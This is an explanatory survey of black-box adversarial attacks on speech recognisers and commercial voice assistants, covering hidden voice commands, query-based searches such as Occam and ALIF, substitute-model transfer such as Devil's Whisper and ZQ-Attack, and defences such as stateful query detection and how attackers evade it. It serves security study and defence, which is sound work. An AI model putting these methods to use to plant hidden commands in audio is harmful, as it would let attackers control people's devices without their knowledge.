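# Black-box adversarial attacks on speech recognition systems and commercial voice assistants

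## How speech recognisers work and what a black-box attacker can see

An adversarial attack on speech recognition alters a sound so that a speech recogniser, which turns recorded speech into text, outputs words that the attacker chose but a person nearby does not hear. The attack is black-box when the attacker has no access to the parameters the recogniser learned in training or to its gradients, which show how a small change in the sound would change the output. Attacks on commercial systems are normally black-box because the companies keep their models secret. The usual worry is about voice assistants, the phone apps and smart speakers that carry out spoken commands. Some of them can open doors and place calls, and any sound that reaches the microphone may contain a command.

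*Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) reports tests from 2019 in which a loudspeaker played an altered song to an Amazon Echo smart speaker from up to two metres away. The Echo recognised the command "Echo, turn off the light", and the light went out. No participant in the team's listening test could identify a command in such recordings after hearing them once. The song is the carrier, the sound the researchers added to it is the perturbation, and the command is the target phrase. The carrier and perturbation together make an adversarial example, an input altered to make a model misinterpret it.

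### From sound to text

A microphone turns air pressure into a stream of numbers, typically 16,000 samples a second. The recogniser first removes frequencies outside the range of the human voice and stretches too quiet to contain speech. It then cuts the rest into overlapping frames, usually about 20 milliseconds long, and computes how much energy each frame has at each frequency. Arranged in time order, these measurements form a spectrogram. Further steps imitate the ear by grouping the frequencies into bands that widen towards the high end and by putting loudness on a logarithmic scale. Older recognisers then compress the bands into a few numbers per frame, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. According to *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), designers were increasingly skipping that compression because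 neural networks can handle the overlapping information in the bands without it.

Up to this point, the processing is fixed arithmetic that engineers wrote by hand. It discards information, so many different sounds produce the same features.

The acoustic model, today a neural network, takes the features and gives every frame a set of probabilities, one for each possible phoneme (a unit of sound) or character. A decoder has to turn these into words. One common scheme, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds a "blank" symbol to the alphabet and reads a sequence of frames by merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks, so that "ll-occ-k" becomes "lock". Many frame sequences reduce to the same phrase, and the probability of the phrase is the sum over all of them:

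Pr(phrase) = Σ over sequences π that reduce to the phrase of Π over frames i of yᵢ(πᵢ)

Here yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability the model assigns in frame i to π's character for that frame. No decoder can check every phrase, so most use beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial transcripts as it moves through the recording. A language model then favours likely sequences of words, which is how a recogniser tells "flour" from "flower". *SoK*, a survey of attacks on speech systems (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), gives the example of a recording of "lock" for which the system might assign 90 per cent to "lock", 7 per cent to "look" and 3 per cent to the non-word "lokk". Most users see only the most probable transcript. A voice assistant has one more stage, which works out what action the text calls for.

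Newer end-to-end systems train most of this chain as a single network. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), another survey, describes an encoder that processes the audio and one of three mechanisms that produce the text: CTC, a transducer, or an attention-based decoder. CTC models are prone to linguistic mistakes and often need a separate language model, as *Too Good to Be True* (2026) notes, whereas a transducer's decoder is trained with the rest of the network. Some recent designs use large language models or their type of decoder. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) adds such a decoder to an encoder that reads the raw waveform, and *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026) lists systems, such as Qwen3-ASR, that join a pretrained speech encoder to a pretrained language model.

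The term "end-to-end" is used loosely, though. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser whose Mozilla version attack researchers have used heavily, is called end-to-end but still begins by computing mel-frequency features. An attack that exploits this hand-written feature step may not work against a network that learns its own features.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

Let f be the recogniser, x the carrier, δ the perturbation and t the target phrase. A targeted attack looks for a δ such that

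f(x + δ) = t, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation, for instance the largest change to any one sample, and ε is the limit that the attacker sets to keep the change hard to notice. An untargeted attack asks only that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), so any error will do. That is a weak goal against a voice assistant: Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, point out that making a recogniser write "test sentense" for "test sentence" does little for anyone. It makes more sense for a caller who wants to keep a conversation out of an automatic surveillance transcript. Targeted attacks also vary in difficulty, and it may be easier to push "lock" to "clock" than to "open".

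An attacker with full (white-box) access can search by minimising the size of δ plus a penalty for how far the output is from t, using the gradient to decide which way to move every sample at once. A black-box attacker has to search without the gradient, and how hard this is depends on what the recogniser returns for each query, meaning each recording sent to it.

In the most permissive setting still called black-box, the attacker can see the probability the model assigns to every character in every frame. Taori and colleagues assumed this access in their 2019 attack on DeepSpeech. Commercial services do not return these probabilities, and Abdullah and colleagues class the attack as grey-box.

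Some services return a confidence score, a single number for how sure the system is of its transcript. An attacker can use it to tell a barely recognised phrase from a firmly recognised one, though it gives no information about individual frames. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) surveyed five commercial speech-to-text services in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*. Google and Microsoft returned confidence scores, while Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only the transcript. They add that a provider could hide the scores with almost no effect on ordinary users, so an attack that depends on them would be easy to block.

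An attacker who sees only the transcript can tell whether a recording produces the target phrase, but not whether a failed recording came close. The recordings that succeed occupy a tiny region of all possible sounds. Zheng and colleagues express this by giving every failed recording an infinite penalty, so the penalty cannot guide the search until it is already inside that region.

Finally, the attacker may be unable to send any queries. For example, Apple offered no public transcription service for Siri when *Devil's Whisper* was written. The attacker must then make the adversarial example on another model and rely on it also working on the target, which is called transfer. Even where queries are possible, most proprietary services charge for each one, and sending many near-identical recordings may alert the provider.

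Speech is also harder to attack than images, where most of this research began, partly because there are more values to adjust. Zheng and colleagues say a typical speech input has nearly 100,000 values, or about six seconds of sound, compared with 28 × 28 pixels in a standard test image of a handwritten digit. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, since the face-recognition inputs in the same paper have 112 × 112 × 3 values, or about 38,000. Neighbouring samples of sound also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot sensibly adjust them one by one.

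The output causes an attacker more trouble because a recogniser can produce text of any length, whereas an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. The attack also has to produce the target phrase exactly. DeepSpeech chooses one of 28 symbols (26 letters, the space and the blank) in each frame, at 50 frames a second. This allows about 10⁷² symbol sequences for one second of sound, although many of them reduce to the same text.

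Feature extraction, which processes the audio before it reaches the model, also makes attacks harder. Carlini and Wagner tried a method that often fools image classifiers with a single step along the gradient. On speech, it could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen phrase, because feature extraction and the network's many recurrent steps make the output too nonlinear in the input. A black-box attacker faces the same difficulty without gradients to guide the search.

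### How quiet, and how often

Researchers usually report the loudness of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the average power of the carrier with that of the perturbation:

SNR (in decibels) = 10 × log₁₀(P_carrier / P_perturbation)

The perturbation has one hundredth of the carrier's power at 20 dB and one tenth at 10 dB, so a higher figure means a quieter perturbation.

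The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is only a rough guide to what people hear, because it averages over the whole recording and ignores what the added sound is like. Suppose a ten-second song of steady loudness has an SNR of 20 dB. If the whole perturbation falls within one second, the SNR during that second is only 10 dB, and a listener may well notice. A louder perturbation that blends into the drums might go unnoticed. Listening tests are better evidence where a study includes them, although their results also depend on what listeners are asked.

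Success rates can be measured per command or per play. Success per command is the share of target phrases for which at least one recording works under the study's rule. Success per play is the share of plays of a recording that make the device act. The two rates hardly differ when an attacker sends a file straight to a transcription service, because the same file usually produces the same result. They can differ widely in over-the-air attacks, where a loudspeaker plays the sound and the device's microphone picks it up.

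Papers count success differently, so readers need to know each paper's rule before comparing percentages. In *Devil's Whisper* (October 2019), Chen and colleagues counted a command as successful if the device carried it out at least twice in no more than 30 plays. By that rule, 49 of 50 commands (98 per cent) succeeded, but only 38 of the 50 worked in more than a third of their plays. In 2021, Zheng and colleagues required only one success within three plays. A recording with an independent one-in-five chance of working on each play would pass that test about half the time.

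### The first attacks

The earliest attacks of this family used commands that the recogniser understood but human listeners did not. In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues reduced ordinary spoken commands to the features that a recogniser uses, then rebuilt a sound from those features alone, which removed much of what human listeners rely on. They played the results to Google Now, the assistant on a Samsung phone, from speakers about 30 centimetres away in a fairly quiet room, and every command they had selected worked. More than 95 per cent of listeners transcribed the original "OK Google" perfectly, while the median attempt at the distorted version got as many sounds wrong as the phrase contains. The team had favoured the versions that earlier listeners found hardest, so these figures describe the attack at its best.

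In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues repeated the method with background noise and the phones about three metres from the speakers. The results varied widely by phrase. The phones recognised the distorted "OK Google" in 95 per cent of trials, while listeners transcribed it correctly only 22 per cent of the time. For "Call 911", the phones' recognition rate was 40 per cent and the listeners' transcriptions were 94 per cent correct. The researchers had thought that recording was unintelligible, and they attributed their mistake partly to already knowing what it said.

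A white-box version, built with full knowledge of the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx, was much harder for people to understand. Sphinx recognised the command in 82 of 100 plays, but only one of 377 human transcriptions conveyed its meaning. The command took 32 hours to produce.

People probably take in more than that near-zero figure suggests. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, made new speech clips with the same white-box method and set easier tasks than transcription. In five experiments with 100 recruits each, participants could sometimes tell the distorted speech from closely matched non-speech, finish a familiar saying after hearing its distorted opening, or solve a simple sum. A person in the room may not understand the command but still realise that the sound is speech aimed at the phone.

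Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, turned the idea into a general method. Since many sounds share the same features, they could distort a command in ways that the early processing ignores, in seconds and without knowing anything about the model behind it. All 12 speech and speaker recognition models that they tried gave way, seven of them proprietary. The recordings still sound like bursts of noise, however, which is a poor disguise compared with a song. (Inaudible attacks are a separate matter: they carry the command on ultrasound and exploit the microphone hardware, not the way the recogniser interprets audible sound.)

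Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack is the landmark example of an attack that leaves the carrier sounding like itself. They took 100 recordings of speech, picked ten wrong transcripts for each, and followed the gradient of the CTC probability back through DeepSpeech and its feature extraction to the individual samples. Every attempt succeeded. The average perturbation was 31 dB quieter than the carrier, measured by the loudest samples instead of average power. That is roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. Classical music also worked as a carrier, but it needed a louder perturbation.

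Random noise too weak to disturb the recognition of normal speech was enough to stop the recogniser from transcribing these adversarial examples as the target phrase. To withstand such noise, the perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder, and to withstand MP3 compression, about 15 dB louder. A refined version of the attack reduced the average perturbation to 38 dB below the carrier but was reliable only with the simplest decoder. With beam search, the output often resembled the target phrase without matching it. None of the examples survived being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Carlini and Wagner left both playback and transfer to other recognisers as open questions. Both arise with a commercial voice assistant, which exposes no gradients and listens through a microphone.

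## Searching for an attack by querying the recogniser

Without a gradient, an attacker can still change a recording at random, send it to the recogniser and keep the changes that help. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, preprint 2018, published 2019) used this kind of search to make DeepSpeech output chosen phrases. The method requires the recogniser's internal probabilities. Later attacks needed only the transcript and far fewer queries, though the one that uses the fewest queries no longer hides the command in a song.

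### Measuring a near miss

A search needs some way to tell which of two failed recordings came closer. Taori and colleagues used the CTC loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the recogniser assigns to the target phrase:

CTC loss = −log Pr(target phrase)

That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the frame sequences that reduce to the phrase. For the target "abb", for example, these sequences include "aabεεb" and "abbεbb", where the blank, ε, stops the two b's from merging into one.

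If a change to the recording raises that sum from 2 to 4 per cent, the transcript may stay the same because some other text is still more probable. But the loss falls from 3.9 to 3.2 (using natural logarithms), so the attacker knows that the change helped.

### Breeding a recording

The search is a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of identical copies of the carrier. In each generation, it scores every recording by its CTC loss and picks parents from the best, favouring those with the lowest loss. Each child takes about half its samples from one parent and half from the other, which is called crossover. The algorithm then mutates the child by adding random noise to some of its samples. Taori and colleagues filtered this noise to leave only high frequencies, where human hearing is less sensitive and the noise interferes less with the voice.

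Mutation is the only source of new sound, so its rate matters. If mutations are rare, a change that would help only in combination with others dies out before the others arrive. If they are too common, the noise swamps the progress already made. The team therefore let the rate depend on how the search was going:

p_new = α × p_old + β / |current score − previous score|

Here p is the probability that any one sample mutates, α and β are constants, and the scores are the best in the current and previous generations. When the search stalls, the two scores are nearly equal, so the fraction grows and mutations become more frequent. The team called this "momentum", after a similar technique in gradient-based training.

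Random changes work well while many different changes would help. Once the transcript is within two letters of the target, only a few changes in the right places will do, and the algorithm switches to estimating the gradient. It nudges one sample by a small amount h, queries the recogniser and works out how much the loss moved:

slope at sample i ≈ [loss(x with sample i raised by h) − loss(x)] / h

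A five-second clip at 16,000 samples a second has 80,000 samples, so estimating the full gradient once would take 80,000 queries, and the search needs a new gradient after every step. Taori and colleagues instead tested 100 randomly chosen samples in each generation. This estimates the gradient for only one sample in 800, but it still gives the search more information than random mutation does.

### What the 2018 attack achieved

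The team took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech, and gave each a target of two words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common in English. Within 1,000 generations, 22 per cent of the clips produced the target exactly, and 35 per cent did so within the limit of 3,000. The final transcripts differed from the target by an average of 2.3 single-character insertions, deletions or replacements. The altered recordings had a 94.6 per cent correlation with the originals, which corresponds to an SNR of only about 9 dB if the added noise is unrelated to the originals. High-pitched noise may be less noticeable than that figure implies.

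The paper also reports a "similarity" of 89.25 per cent between output and target, which flatters the attack. The formula is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance between output and target) / (length of the original transcript)

The number of edits should be divided by the length of the target. The published averages imply original transcripts of roughly 21 characters, and a two-word target is usually much shorter. For a target of ten characters, 2.3 edits would give a similarity of 77 per cent. Taori and colleagues argue that near misses can still count because people and software tolerate typing errors, but two or three wrong letters in a two-word command can easily make a different word.

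The test conditions were also very different from those of a commercial voice assistant. The attack worked on one open-source recogniser, DeepSpeech, whose output probabilities the team could read, and it used audio files rather than sound played through a loudspeaker. The team also simplified the decoding by taking the single most likely character in each frame, instead of using DeepSpeech's normal beam search with 500 candidates.

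Zheng and colleagues later estimated that the attack needs about 300,000 queries. When they reran it in 2021 with a limit of 200,000 queries (100,000 for songs), it succeeded on one recording in ten for each of three kinds of carrier. In the same rerun, a 2021 refinement that chooses more carefully which samples to test succeeded on an average of about six in ten.

Taori and colleagues built on an earlier genetic attack by Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, *Did You Hear That?* (2018), which succeeded 87 per cent of the time. Taori's success rate was lower, at 35 per cent, mostly because the task was harder. The earlier attack targeted a small network that sorts recordings into at most 50 single words, so it only had to change a recording's label, whereas DeepSpeech can output text of any length.

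### Starting from the command

Zheng and colleagues' own attack, Occam (2021), needs only the transcript. Transcripts alone can't guide a search that starts from the carrier, so Occam starts from a synthetic voice speaking the command, which the recogniser already transcribes correctly. The search moves this recording towards the carrier in small steps and keeps a step only if the transcript still matches the command. The attacker can measure the distance to the carrier without querying the recogniser, and so can discard a step that moves away from the carrier before using a query on it.

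Occam first runs a binary search over blends of the two recordings to find roughly where the command stops being recognised. From there it takes random steps, making larger ones in directions that have worked before. Learning these directions for all the values at once would be too slow because there are so many, so Occam splits the values into groups and improves one group at a time, holding the rest at their best settings so far. The groups change during the search because values that depend on one another at the start may not do so later.

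The team tested ten commands, such as "open the door" and "call my wife", on the speech-to-text services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek. All ten worked on all five services, at a mean SNR of 14.37 dB. Each recording took 30,000 queries, or 10,000 on Google.

Occam's perfect success rate is weak evidence of a good search, because a method that starts from the spoken command can hardly fail. Even a poor search ends with a recording that the service understands, though the command in it is too loud. Zheng and colleagues ran five other methods of this kind, and each scored ten out of ten on every service. The methods differ in how loud they leave the command. The ratio of carrier to perturbation averaged between 6.2 and 8.5 dB for the other five, compared with 14.37 dB for Occam. The carrier has about seven times the power of the perturbation at 8.5 dB and about 27 times at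 14.37 dB. In the team's listening test, most people heard talking in recordings at 12 dB, but only about a quarter did at 16 dB.

*MixedTruth* (2026) reports the same problem with a detector of synthetic audio, which the researchers attacked using HopSkipJump, one of the five rivals in the Occam comparison. Within 100 queries, nearly every recording was classified as the target class, but only 0.13 per cent also met the study's other conditions, which include preserving the words and the speaker's identity. After 5,000 queries, the figure was still below 10 per cent.

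In a further test of Occam on Alibaba's service, all 60 commands worked, but the SNR ranged from about 9 dB for "turn off the window" to 38 dB for "what time is it". Reducing the sampling rate to 12,000 samples per second and then restoring it made all the recordings fail, although an attacker who knew of this step could allow for it during the search. An untargeted attack is far easier, since 200 queries were enough to cause some error on each of the five services, at SNRs of about 29 to 40 dB.

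### Cheaper searches

An attacker can use the words in a wrong transcript to guide a search. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds short fragments of speech to a spoken word and keeps each fragment that brings the transcript closer to the target. In the paper's illustration, "stop" becomes "stopwhat", then "stalk what", then "back what" and finally "backward". The attack then makes the added sound quieter. Producing a chosen phrase took about 1,500 queries and succeeded 68 per cent of the time, while causing any error took about 300. The attack failed on some targets, such as turning "call mom" into "call 911" on Google's service.

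*ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cuts the number of queries much further by moving the search into a speech synthesiser. A synthesiser first converts text into linguistic features, which are numbers that represent what to say. It turns these into a spectrogram and then into sound. ALIF alters the features to move the spectrogram as far as possible from that of normal speech, then blurs the spectrogram. The attacker owns the synthesiser and can use its gradients freely, so they query the attacked service only to check that it still recognises the command.

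ALIF and Occam therefore have nearly opposite aims. Occam makes the command as quiet as it can inside another recording, whereas ALIF uses no carrier and distorts the command as much as it can while the recogniser still transcribes it correctly. The result is garbled speech, much closer to the distorted commands of 2015 and 2016 than to an altered song. Cheng and colleagues suggest hiding it in a video, where viewers might blame the garbled sound on a poor connection while the automatic subtitles display an insult.

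They tested ten commands and two sentences on services from Amazon, Microsoft, iFlytek and Tencent. With the best of seven settings, the attack worked on 46 of the 48 combinations of phrase and service (95.8 per cent), using about 35 queries per recording. The average across all seven settings was about 91 per cent. The team made ten recordings for each phrase and kept the best, so each finished command took closer to 350 queries. That is about 1 per cent of the 30,000 used by Occam, and well under the roughly 1,500 used by *Devil's Whisper*. A version that sent only one query per recording, to check the finished sound, succeeded for about a third of the phrases.

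The team also uploaded recordings that had worked on the speech services of Amazon, Microsoft and iFlytek to subtitling services from the same companies, without adapting them. Fifteen of 33 produced the intended subtitles.

Cheng and colleagues expected ALIF recordings to keep working after updates more often than altered songs do, because the search does not push them right up to the point where recognition fails. They made a set of working recordings on 1 October 2022 and retested them on 1 January 2023. All the Amazon recordings still worked, as did 94 per cent of those for Tencent, 92 per cent for Microsoft and 74 per cent for iFlytek. The trial lasted only three months and gives little evidence about the services of 2026.

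### Tests on newer systems

Most studies from 2025 and 2026 have pursued easier goals than making the recogniser output a chosen command. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, attacked Whisper, which uses the transformer networks common in current recognisers. Like ALIF, their method changes a synthesiser's internal features, and it uses only the transcript that the recogniser returns. It searches for natural-sounding speech that loses some of its content words in transcription, and it succeeded in 98 per cent of cases. They did not try to produce particular phrases, which they considered impractical because a recogniser can output so many different texts.

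Wilbrand Peña and colleagues also tried SMACK, a 2023 attack that uses a genetic search and gradient estimation to alter the rhythm and intonation of synthetic speech. On Whisper, they aimed only to cause errors and succeeded every time, but the audio was badly degraded. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) had already repeated SMACK on DeepSpeech 2, an older recogniser, and found a success rate of 87.6 per cent, compared with the 88.3 per cent first reported.

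*IO-RAE* (2026) reports that Google's commercial speech recogniser failed on all 50 altered clips, having transcribed each correctly before it was altered. The alterations were meant to protect speakers' privacy, so any transcript that lost the content was enough. These results make it likely that current recognisers can still be confused, but they are weak evidence that an attacker could make one output a chosen command.

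### Making queries less useful

Hiding confidence scores has little downside for a provider, but it no longer stops every attack of this kind, since Occam, PhantomSound and ALIF all work from transcripts. It still deprives attackers of a powerful aid. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking. With 50 queries to a system that returned similarity scores, they impersonated enrolled speakers up to 91.65 per cent of the time. They also point out that an app may show its user only a yes or no while the server's reply still contains the score, so the provider has to remove it from the reply as well.

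Query fees do little to deter an attacker. Cheng and colleagues cite a price of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google, or 0.4 cents each. At that rate, Occam's 10,000 queries cost $40, and the roughly 350 needed for an ALIF command cost $1.40. Time can be a bigger obstacle. Guo and colleagues measured 0.29 seconds per query on Google but 26 seconds on Amazon, where each file had to pass through cloud storage. An Occam search of 30,000 queries, sent one after another, would take about nine days at Amazon's speed.

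A provider can also watch for the search, because most customers have no reason to send thousands of nearly identical recordings. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed storing a compact description of each query and flagging sequences of queries that are too similar. An attacker can evade per-account checks by opening several accounts, so *Blacklight* (2020) compares queries across all accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), Blacklight cut the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as zero.

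Attackers have since adapted to this defence. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes attacks that adjust the size and direction of each change so that successive queries differ just enough to avoid detection. Loosening the test for similarity catches more of these attacks but also flags more innocent customers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which naturally look alike. Most of this work concerns images, but a speech version might wrongly flag a call centre whose recordings all open with the same announcement.

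Such a detector would probably work best against Occam, which sends tens of thousands of variations on one recording. The services that Zheng and colleagues attacked in 2021 evidently did not block them before their searches finished. ALIF's few dozen queries per recording would be much harder to detect, particularly if the attacker spread them over several accounts.

Restricting access is the most direct defence, and Hwang and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon had limited access to their speaker recognition services by early 2025. The same restriction on speech-to-text would turn away ordinary customers, because it is a general product sold to developers. For *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), the researchers asked providers for permission to use their speech-to-text services in academic attack research, and Google and Amazon confirmed that they could.

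## Building an attack on substitute models

An attacker who controls a recogniser similar to the target can use its gradients to build the adversarial recording, then send only the finished recording to the target. This avoids most or all of the queries that searching on the target would require, but it works only if the recording transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

### The dispute over transfer

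An altered picture that fools one image classifier often fools others, even those with a very different design. Abdullah and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adversarial audio rarely transfers between speech recognisers in this way. They trained two recognisers with the same architecture, data, settings and random seeds, and found that adversarial examples optimised on one were extremely unlikely to work on the other. Their conclusion covers only gradient-based attacks, not the garbled commands of 2019.

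The usual explanation for poor transfer between models is overfitting. The optimisation stops once one model outputs the target phrase, so the perturbation suits that model's quirks. The 2021 survey *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* argued that gradient-based transfer is nevertheless feasible, and later work linked its success to the models' architecture and pretraining.

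The attacks on commercial services partly support both sides. Simple transfer from one model mostly failed, and the attacks that succeeded combined transfer with something else.

### Devil's Whisper

In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen and colleagues first tried simple transfer, using an existing white-box method to hide commands in songs with a large open-source recogniser, the ASpIRE model from the Kaldi toolkit. Google's service picked up only fragments from a few of the songs, such as "Hey Google" or "phone". The team then added momentum, so that each step used accumulated gradients from earlier steps as well as the latest one. This steadied the search and produced some recordings that transferred, though few worked on most services.

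Their solution was to train a second, much smaller model to imitate the target service on a handful of commands. They had synthetic voices speak ten commands, then made many variants by adding noise and speeding up or slowing down the speech. They sent these to the service and kept the ones it transcribed correctly with high confidence. Recognisers differ in which distorted clips they transcribe correctly, so the clips they kept contain information about the target service.

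Collecting the clips took about 1,500 queries, or about 150 for each of the ten commands, not counting later checks. The team trained the small model on these clips and several hours of ordinary recorded speech. Without the ordinary speech, the model would have learned little beyond the ten commands. When the team used too little ordinary speech, two of the ten commands failed on Microsoft's service.

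The attack then alternates between the two models. It alters the song for a while by following the large model's gradient, makes further changes using the small model, and returns to the large model if the attack has not yet succeeded. The large model is used to give the song the general sound of the command, and the small one to adjust that sound to how the target recognizes speech.

The attacker periodically sends the current version of the recording to the service. The interval between these queries shrinks as more words of the command appear in the transcript. One matching word halves it, and two cut it to a third. Words that only sound like those in the command also count as matches. The search continues after its first success because a recording that works as a file may fail on a device.

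Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the command "clear notification" and Amazon's transcription service. After the song had passed through the large model, the small one and the large one again, Amazon transcribed it as "I don't". In the next round on the small model, the transcript became "notification" between the 10th and 30th steps and "clear notification" between the 48th and 60th. The team attributes this to the small model's training on Amazon's responses to that phrase, but offers the example as an intuition, not a proof.

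The table shows the October 2019 results for files sent directly to the services. Each figure is the number of commands, out of ten, for which at least one recording worked.

| Service | Large open model alone | Both models | Mean SNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, phone-call model | 10 | 10 | 11.97 |
| Google, command model | 0 | 10 | 9.39 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 10 | 13.36 |
| IBM | 3 | 10 | 10.06 |
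| Amazon Transcribe | 1 | 4 | 11.21 |

Amazon's low figure is not good evidence of a stronger defence. The service also failed to recognise some of the plain synthetic commands, particularly the word "Echo", so the team had fewer and poorer clips to train on.

The choice of song also mattered. The team tried four commands on a three-second excerpt from each of the 100 songs in a Billboard chart, and each command worked with 56 to 60 of them. Some of those recordings were noticeable to listeners.

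Two further tests suggest that the attack needs both models and the imitation training. In the first, Chen and colleagues dropped the large model and gave the small one far more data, using 5,100 queries. In the second, they kept both models but did not train the small one on Google's responses. Only one of four commands worked on Google's command model in each test, whereas the full method had succeeded with every command on that service. Four commands is a small sample, but the large model alone had also failed in all ten cases on the same service, which supports the same conclusion.

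### A weaker result two years later

Zheng and colleagues reran the attack in 2021 as a comparison for Occam, testing ten commands on each of five services. It succeeded in 27 of 50 cases: five on Google, eight on Microsoft, three on Alibaba, four on Tencent and seven on iFlytek. The original total was 44 of 50, but the two figures measure different things.

Three of the five services were new and returned no confidence scores, so Zheng and colleagues had to skip the step that discards clips the service barely recognised. The commands also differed, and the companies could have changed their systems in the intervening two years.

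The comparison is closer for Google and Microsoft because, according to the notes to the results, the team followed the original procedure on both. The score still fell from ten to five on Google's command model and from ten to eight on Microsoft. Updates to the services, the new commands, or less careful adjustment of a rival method could explain the fall, but the rerun shows that the near-perfect scores of 2019 did not carry over easily to other conditions.

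Zheng and colleagues also point out that a trained substitute covers only a limited set of phrases. An attacker who wants a new command may have to collect new clips and retrain the substitute, which Occam does not require.

### Attacks that send no queries

Zheng and colleagues' second attack, NI-Occam, uses the same large Kaldi model as *Devil's Whisper* but never contacts the target. It borrows from model inversion, a technique that reconstructs an input from a model's output. The attacker runs a spoken command through the open model and notes the sequence of sound units that it assigns, then changes the song until the model assigns the same sequence:

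minimise over δ: loss(x + δ + z, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the sequence of sound units and z is random noise. The noise starts very loud, to stop the song from dominating the calculation, and fades as the search goes on. Zheng and colleagues expected the gradient to rebuild the parts of natural speech that matter for recognition, and any recogniser trained on natural speech to respond to them. They aimed the attack at voice assistants, which they considered more sensitive to commands than transcription services, and it worked for about half of the commands they tried.

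ZQ-Attack, described in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), starts from real speech and uses four small open-source recognisers. Two use convolutional networks, which are good at detecting short patterns in sound, and two use transformers, which are better at relating distant parts of a recording.

The attacker lays a synthetic voice speaking the command over a song, then searches for the position where the voice can be quietest while all four models still transcribe the command exactly. This quiet voice is the first version of the perturbation.

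The algorithm then goes through the models in random order. It uses each model to compute a change, taking into account the versions it has just produced with the earlier models in that round, and averages the results before starting another round. The perturbation never exceeds a fixed fraction of the song's level at that moment, so loud passages help to mask it. The attacker keeps a recording only if all four models output the exact command.

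Fang and colleagues tried ten commands on the speech-to-text services of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. All ten worked on all four services, at a mean SNR of 21.91 dB. In the same comparison, Occam also succeeded every time, but at an SNR of 12.54 dB and with 30,000 queries. Another 20 commands also worked on all four services.

These scores again count a command as a success if just one recording works, and ZQ-Attack can produce many recordings per command. An attacker who cannot query the target does not know which of them will work. Fang and colleagues found that, on average, 65 per cent of recordings transferred to the 16 open-source recognisers they tested, but they give no such figure for the commercial services.

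The differences among those 16 recognisers help explain why researchers disagreed about transfer. About 98 per cent of the recordings worked on the medium-sized version of a transformer model whose small version was among the substitutes. Only 16 per cent worked on the medium-sized version of one of the convolutional substitutes, so a shared design does not guarantee transfer. On the large version of OpenAI's Whisper, which is unrelated to the substitutes, more than 80 per cent of the recordings worked for each of at least nine of the ten commands.

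Using more substitutes improved the attack. With one carrier song, the average success rate rose from 81.25 per cent with one substitute to 98.75 per cent with two and 100 per cent with four. The perturbations were also quieter with four substitutes than with one, as the SNR was 5.35 dB higher.

### Transfer or a faint real command?

Even with one substitute model, ZQ-Attack succeeded far more often than attacks built on the large open model alone did on most services in 2019. This may be partly because ZQ-Attack starts from a recording of the command. A good recogniser should understand quiet speech over music, and if the services are only recognising that recording, the result is weak evidence that adversarial perturbations transfer.

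Several of Fang and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. More accurate recognisers were easier to fool, as expected if they were better at detecting a faint voice. The refinement also favours recordings whose mel-frequency features resemble those of the spoken command. Like ordinary speech, the recordings withstood a temporary loss of sampling rate. After the team reduced the rate to 12,000 samples per second and restored it, an average of 9.5 out of 10 commands still worked. The same treatment had disabled every Occam recording in an earlier test.

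Other evidence suggests that the refinement helps. All the substitutes must recognise the quiet voice at the start, so adding more of them can make that voice louder but not quieter. Yet the final recordings were quieter with four substitutes than with one, so the improvement must have come later. In July 2019, Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison for *Devil's Whisper* by mixing plain synthetic commands into songs at the same SNR as their altered songs. Only one of the eight mixtures ever worked on a device, while all eight altered songs worked at least some of the time.

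Listening tests partly support each of the two explanations. Fang and colleagues played the recordings to 38 people, who reported background speech in 15 per cent of cases through laptop speakers and 46 per cent through noise-cancelling headphones. After a second hearing, they recognised about 4 per cent of the commands through the speakers and 23 per cent through the headphones. Some of the speech evidently remains in the recordings, though it is hard to make out in ordinary listening.

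The most informative test would be to measure how often the quiet command works on the services before any refinement, but Fang and colleagues do not report one. Without that result, the safest reading is that ZQ-Attack combines a faint command with changes that make it easier for many recognisers to transcribe. This is compatible with Abdullah and colleagues' finding, which concerned perturbations whose effect depended on one model's gradient.

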